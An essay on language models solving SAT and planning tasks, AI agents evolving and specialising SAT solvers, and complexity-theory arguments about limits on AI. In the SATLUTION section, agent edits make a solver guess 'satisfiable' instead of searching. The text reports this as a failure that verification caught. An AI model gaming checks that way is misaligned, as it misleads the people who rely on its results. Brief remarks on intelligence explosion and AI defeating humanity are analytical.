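R1's written reasoning looked much like the backtracking search of a SAT solver, but it made mistakes that a solver would not, such as checking only 47 of 48 clauses or giving up before it had tried every branch. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, so that extra training, rather than network size, probably accounts for most of the difference between the two models.

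Newer models do better, but the published tests still use small formulas. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and o3 both solved a formula with 12 variables and 52 clauses by working through the DPLL algorithm. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), most models began to fail on SAT at the third difficulty level, while GPT-5 Pro made no errors up to the sixth.

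*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) examines whether accuracy and similar metrics reliably measure how well a language model reasons about SAT formulas. For example, a model that always answers "satisfiable" is right about almost every formula well below the satisfiability threshold and wrong about almost every formula well above it. It can therefore score well on yes-or-no questions without doing any search.

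Language models can solve a wider range of formulas when they reason at length. But a formula with ten variables has only 1,024 assignments, which a conventional program can check in far less than a second. Tests on formulas this small can't show how the effort grows with the number of variables.

### Planning with and without familiar names

The planning tests use newer models and much larger tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains, including towers of up to 477 blocks. The language models had one attempt at each task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. A separate program checked every plan the models produced.

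The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, but it removes the hints that a language model can get from words such as "drive" or "truck".

| System | Tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
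| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were missing. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains anyway, for instance Sokoban from its grid and pushable boxes. In the four domains it never recognised, it solved seven fewer tasks in total, so familiarity with well-known puzzles can't explain most of its success.

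The models' strengths differ from those of the planners. In Spanner, an agent walks along a one-way path and collects single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. When a planner ignores what actions undo, one spanner seems enough for all the nuts, so the planner easily walks into dead ends. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all of them, for which it needed only the simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way. But in Rovers, where a simple algorithm finds a plan in polynomial time, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34.

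The test accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This always works but can take many more moves than necessary. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible.

The language models have therefore solved some planning tasks that the other systems could not, but they use far more computing resources per task. The classical planners typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

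Step-by-step reasoning is also limited by the number of tokens a model can use. On some disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used all 65,536 of its reasoning tokens. The shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi with 16 discs has 65,535 moves, and each takes several tokens to write, so a model can't work through it move by move within that limit. But a program of a few lines can print the whole solution.

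A model can also leave the search to existing software. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, used language models to translate a written task description into a formal planning language, then passed the result to a classical planner. If the translation is correct, the planner's strengths and weaknesses determine which tasks are feasible.

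### Language models that improve SAT solvers

Language models can also improve a solver's code. In *AutoSAT*, Sun, Ye and colleagues let a model rewrite parts of a small CDCL solver called EasySAT, such as its rules for choosing variables and for restarting. Their system tests each new version on one set of formulas and keeps it if it performs better. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, and the much stronger Kissat on four. AutoModSAT, a similar, later system, splits the solver into modules that are easier for a model to edit. The AutoModSAT paper reports a 30 per cent improvement over the best existing solvers.

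Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further with SATLUTION, a system in which language-model agents may change any part of a solver with tens of thousands of lines of code. It started from five solvers that had entered the 2024 SAT Competition and went through 70 rounds:

1. One agent studies the previous results and plans a change.
2. A second agent edits the code.
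3. The new solver runs on formulas with known answers. A program checks every satisfying assignment and every proof of unsatisfiability, and a single error disqualifies the solver.
4. If it passes, it runs on the 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, which takes about an hour on 800 processors, and the agents receive detailed results.

The checks were necessary. In an early trial of 20 rounds without written rules for the agents, seven rounds failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some changes made the solver guess that a formula was satisfiable instead of finding a solution.

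Yu and colleagues then ran the best solvers on the 400 formulas of the 2025 competition, which the agents had not used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344, while the official winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines. The best result is a modest gain of about 4 per cent, which a solver that was only faster by a constant factor could achieve. The test didn't measure how solving time grows within a family of formulas.

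Yu and colleagues describe this as a victory over human-designed solvers. But Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) point out in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that the developers of AE-Kissat-MAB had also used language models. They also note that SATLUTION is closed source, which makes the result hard for others to check.

### A new solver for each family

Sun and colleagues found that their models could not write a competitive CDCL solver from scratch, but more recent agents can write competitive solvers, at least for narrower tasks. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent write a complete solver for logical formulas with equations between unknown functions. The solver was competitive on standard benchmarks, but the agent did not get it to produce full proofs for every unsatisfiable formula.

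Green and colleagues asked an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol to write a separate solver for each of 189 families of SAT formulas. The agent could study 80 per cent of each family's formulas, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. They compared that solver with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the same 80 per cent.

The specialised solvers did better on 121 of the 189 families. Their score combines running time with a penalty for unsolved formulas. Averaged over all families, it was 12 times better, or 5 times better including the time to check the answers. Each solver took about an hour and a half to produce and cost 37 dollars on average.

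Green and colleagues found that the agent worked out what kind of problem the formulas described and picked a suitable known method, and that the solvers contained no new algorithms. In one family, the problem is whether a chessboard can hold more non-attacking rooks than it has rows. This is essentially the pigeonhole principle, which is hard for resolution but easy to settle by counting. The agent's solver recognises the chessboard and counts the rows. For families like this, specialisation can reduce the growth in running time from exponential to polynomial.

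Specialised solvers can be brittle. One family contained a single formula whose variables had been renamed and clauses reordered. By chance it was in the test set, so the agent had never seen a formula like it, and its solver scored about 10,000 times worse on that family than the general solver. Most specialised solvers also reject formulas from other families. In tests on five real applications, specialised solvers beat the existing software on new problems in only two.

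The formulas come from a public collection, so the model may have learned about many of the families during training. This matters less to a company that wants a faster solver than to anyone who wants to know how well the method works on unfamiliar problems. The method should not help with problems that have no pattern an efficient program can detect, and parity with noise seems to be one.

Green and colleagues write that a general solver built from more than a hundred of their prototypes won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition, which is some evidence from outside their own tests. This was apparently the ranking for satisfiable formulas, because they list the combination of Satsuma and Kissat as the overall winner.

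### Using predictions without relying on them

A program can check the answers of the solvers above, which protects users from wrong answers but not from a solver that takes far too long. Researchers who study *algorithms with predictions* look for ways to benefit from good learned predictions while limiting the damage from bad ones.

The standard example is *ski rental*. Renting skis costs 1 per day, buying them costs 100, and the skier does not know how many days she will ski. If she rents for 99 days and buys on day 100, she pays at most 199, and always less than twice what she would have paid with perfect foresight. No fixed rule can guarantee a better ratio.

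Suppose a learned system predicts the number of days. If the skier trusts a prediction of a short season, she will keep renting, and if the season lasts 1,000 days, she will pay 1,000 instead of 100. Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar proposed a compromise in 2018. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, choosing a smaller number the more she trusts the prediction. If the prediction is at least 100 days, she buys on day 100λ. Otherwise she waits until day 100/λ to buy.

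With λ = 1/2, she buys on day 50 or day 200:

- If the system correctly predicts a long season, she pays 149 instead of 100.
- If it predicts a long season but she stops after day 50, she pays 149 instead of 50.
- If it correctly predicts a short season, she only rents, which is the best choice.
- If it predicts a short season but she skis for 200 days or more, she pays 299 instead of 100.

In general, she pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible amount if the prediction is correct, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that amount however wrong it is. With λ = 0.2, these factors are 1.2 and 6. Using the prediction therefore improves the constant when the prediction is good but worsens it when the prediction is bad.

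Ski rental is difficult because the skier lacks information, not because the calculation is hard, but a similar precaution works for SAT. A user can alternate between a specialised solver and a general one, giving each half the processor time, and stop when either finds an answer that passes the check. Apart from checking time, this takes at most about twice as long as the faster solver alone. The combination still needs exponential time on any formula where both solvers do.

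## Arguments from complexity theory to limits on AI

Some writers have used hardness results to argue that AI will remain limited. One argument is that a more intelligent machine would gain little, because the problems it faced would still be too hard. Another is that building a human-like machine by training it on data is intractable.

### A machine that designs its successor

The technologist Ramez Naam wrote two essays against the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs a more intelligent AI, which designs a still more intelligent one, and so on. He argued that most interesting problems become harder much faster than they grow, and that designing a mind is probably one of them. He calculated that if the difficulty grows as the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself,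 since √2 is about 70 per cent of 2.

Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the AI could do better by copying itself. The figure also assumes that the team can design an AI no more intelligent than itself, even though it has just built one twice as intelligent.

Naam's second essay used a more consistent model, in which an agent of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. If the design work an agent can do is proportional to its intelligence, and difficulty again grows as the square of the new agent's intelligence, an agent of intelligence I can create one of intelligence 2√I. Successive generations have intelligence 1, 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and the sequence levels off at 4. If difficulty instead grows exponentially, as e to the power of the new agent's intelligence, an agent of intelligence I can create one of intelligence 2 + ln I, and the sequence levels off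 at about 3.1.

As Naam acknowledged, the model leaves out better hardware. If computing power doubles every generation and difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, intelligence also doubles every generation. If difficulty grows exponentially with intelligence instead, intelligence eventually rises by only about 0.7 per generation. The outcome depends on how the difficulty of designing minds grows, which nobody has measured. NP-hardness can't settle this because it concerns how solving time grows with the size of an input, and intelligence is not the size of an input.

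Gwern adds that an intelligence explosion could have enormous consequences even if it eventually levelled off well above human intelligence.

### The argument premise by premise

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued in a similar way that people who work on the hardest mathematical problems need not fear for their jobs, because some problems will always be difficult for computers. Gwern reconstructs the reasoning behind such claims as follows:

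1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. An AI that became the best agent would therefore have only small long-term consequences.
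7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together do too.

He accepts the logic but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false, and he also doubts the seventh.

He disputes the first premise by pointing out that agents rarely need exact answers to every instance of a general problem. They can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way follows barcodes on the floor. Myhrvold himself cited chess and Go as impressive achievements of AI, but on boards of unlimited size these games are at least as hard as NP-complete problems. AI systems have now produced the claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, so employment in his own field looks less secure.

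### What more computing power buys

The third premise holds for some problems but not others. The table shows the largest instance an agent can solve with a trillion steps and with a thousand times as many.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n with 10¹² steps | Largest n with 10¹⁵ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 |
| 1.3ⁿ | 105 | 131 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 289 | 362 |
| n² | 1 million | about 32 million |

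A thousandfold increase in computing power adds 10 variables to the largest problem solvable in a given time if the running time grows as 2ⁿ, and 26 if it grows as 1.3ⁿ. If the running time grows as n², the same increase multiplies the size of that problem by about 32.

A better algorithm can help far more than extra computing power. Replacing an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes 1.1ⁿ lets the same computer solve problems about seven times as large. To solve a problem with 289 variables using the old algorithm, the agent would need about 10⁷⁵ times as much computing power. If a more intelligent agent is better at finding such algorithms, its advantage may be much larger than its hardware alone would provide.

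An AI system can find a better algorithm only if one exists. Specialised solvers written by AI systems have reduced running time from exponential to polynomial for some families of formulas with a recognisable pattern, such as chessboard problems. Nobody has found anything comparable for random formulas near the satisfiability threshold.

Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, writes that P ≠ NP would imply nothing about the differences between humans and machines, since it would plausibly constrain brains as much as computers. He argues that robots would only need imperfect heuristics better than ours to defeat humanity, and would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

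### When small advantages add up

Gwern disputes the fourth premise by arguing that small advantages can bring large rewards in a competition. A runner can win a race by a hundredth of a second. If a shipping company's profit is 3 per cent of its revenue and better planning saves it 1 per cent of revenue, its profit rises by a third.

The shipping example works only if existing software leaves that much to save. The best tour found so far of 1.9 million places is within 0.05 per cent of optimal, so a more intelligent planner could hardly shorten it. The planner would have to find savings in less well-defined tasks, such as forecasting demand or deciding where to put depots.

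Gwern objects to the fifth premise on the grounds that small advantages can accumulate. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 points per game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Likewise, an economy that grows one percentage point faster than another doubles in size relative to it in about 70 years.

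The seventh premise doesn't account for how easily software can be copied. A country may need millions of young players and 15 years of training to produce one Go champion, but anyone with enough hardware can run a thousand copies of a Go program. If a thousand copies work together on one problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, they can handle only about 10 more variables than one copy could in the same time, as in the table. But they can also work on a thousand separate problems, and most of an economy's work consists of separate problems.

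Gwern also looks for evidence in animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. He remarks that cats are not as good at catching mice as one might expect from having about eleven times as many neurons. He concludes that brains already face diminishing returns, which did not stop humans from transforming the planet. This evidence is suggestive at best, because neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence; elephants, for example, have three times as many neurons as people.

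### Limits that no agent can escape

Gwern concludes that we can infer little from complexity classes about what AI can do, except that neither humans nor machines are omnipotent. That limit is still real. If problems with n variables need about 2ⁿ steps, 10⁵⁰ times as much computing power lets a solver handle only 166 more variables. However intelligent it was, an AI would usually fail to find the exact optimum of a large unstructured problem or work out the secret behind a well-designed code. It might still steal the secret from a careless employee, since attackers often get around a code without breaking it.

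These limits depend on unproven conjectures, and they still allow a great deal of progress. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes the present as "Optiland", where AI and other advances provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring while codes remain unbroken. This judgement is informal, but it fits the evidence that learned systems have done well on many problems with exploitable structure, since cryptographers design their problems without such structure.

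### Learning to behave like a human

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a 1992 theorem by Blum and Rivest showing that training a neural network can be hard. It concerns networks with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which either fires or doesn't. Deciding whether some choice of weights lets such a network classify a given set of examples without error is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and engineers avoid its exact conditions by using larger networks and accepting some errors.

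Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present a more ambitious theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a machine could in principle reproduce it. But they claim that nobody can feasibly produce such a machine by learning from data.

Dr Ingenia is an imagined engineer who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and she can draw as many error-free examples as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation s, written as n bits, with something a person might do in it. For every s, the human-like behaviours form a subset B_s of the set B of all possible behaviours.

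In the problem they call *AI-by-Learning*, Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

Pr[ A(s) ∈ B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like, and they assume it is the same for every situation. If 4 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like, the chance is about 0.4 per cent. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in n. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to beat chance by only one in a million. Dr Ingenia may also fail most of the time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by a polynomial either.

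### The reduction

Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this undemanding task is intractable. They start from a problem they call *Perfect-vs-Chance*, in which a solver receives random n-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a number k. The solver also knows that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly, or
- no program of size at most k does noticeably better than guessing.

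The two cases could hardly be more different, but Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would do it as follows:

1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the only human-like behaviour. Guessing then succeeds half the time. Set K = k.
2. Run the learning method many times and collect the programs it finds. If it succeeds once in 10,000 runs, for example, 50,000 runs produce at least one success with probability above 99 per cent.
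3. Test each program on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. If not, no such program does.

In the first case, the learning method is guaranteed to find a program that beats chance often enough, while in the second no such program exists. So if NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms, no fast method solves AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the *Ingenia theorem*.

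They conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. In their view, present AI systems are "decoys", which seem human-like only because the tests are not rigorous enough. They add that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because if putting the pieces together were feasible, the whole task would be too.

### Whose behaviour the proof covers

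Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof addresses a different problem from the informal argument. The informal argument is about examples of human behaviour, but the reduction gives the learning method whatever examples a Perfect-vs-Chance instance contains, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on these examples.

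The gap is clearest with the quantifiers written out:

The argument proves that for every efficient learning method, there is a distribution of examples on which the method fails. To establish a limit on AI, it would need to prove that every efficient learning method fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy compares this mistake to calling one particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. He also shows that the argument proves too much, because the proof would still go through if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large image collection that neural networks have learned to classify well. The same reasoning would also imply that no machine can feasibly learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

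This objection is convincing. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But requiring a method to learn from any source of examples makes the task much harder, and this can outweigh their simplifications.

The theorem's low bar also counts against their interpretation. Suppose the situation is the first half of a sentence and the behaviour is the next word. A random word rarely fits, but a language model usually picks a word that a person might have written. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples that success in simple situations will not carry over to complex ones. They may be right, but the theorem does not show this for human behaviour.

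### Can the proof be repaired?

The theorem does require that a polynomial-time program be able to generate the examples. This restriction is far too weak to single out human behaviour, although Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has presented it as significant. For example, the restriction allows an imaginary population whose every action is the output of a cryptographic function.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn well from photographs partly because they are built to detect local patterns first. A suitable bias might also make human behaviour learnable, and no theorem rules this out.

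A further obstacle resembles the fact that no single formula is hard for every algorithm. If human thinking is a computation, some program behaves as people do, and a "learning method" that ignored its data and printed that program would succeed immediately. Nobody knows the program, but because it exists, no theorem of this kind can hold for human behaviour alone. Such a theorem would have to cover a large family of possible minds and show that what engineers know about people doesn't narrow the family enough to make learning tractable.

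One might instead look for human behaviour that is hard to learn. For example, people can carry out a cryptographic calculation with pen and paper, and a machine that saw only the inputs and results could not learn to imitate them. Guerzhoy points out that the task may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out a secret key that the person used, the machine is certain to fail, but this failure is uninteresting.

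He does not claim that human-like AI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

### More recent sceptics

Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest returned to the use of AI in psychology in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. In a Radboud University news item about the article, van Rooij warns researchers against treating AI "as if it's a cheat code". That advice could be sound even if the Ingenia theorem does not apply to human behaviour, because a system can imitate people well without explaining how they think.

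*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible, not just difficult. It rejects the argument that brains are physical systems, physical systems are computable, and therefore computers can do whatever brains do. It also argues that recent benchmark audits undermine the evidence for general capabilities. Hardness results such as NP-completeness can't support the claim of impossibility, because they concern problems that a computer can solve given enough time.
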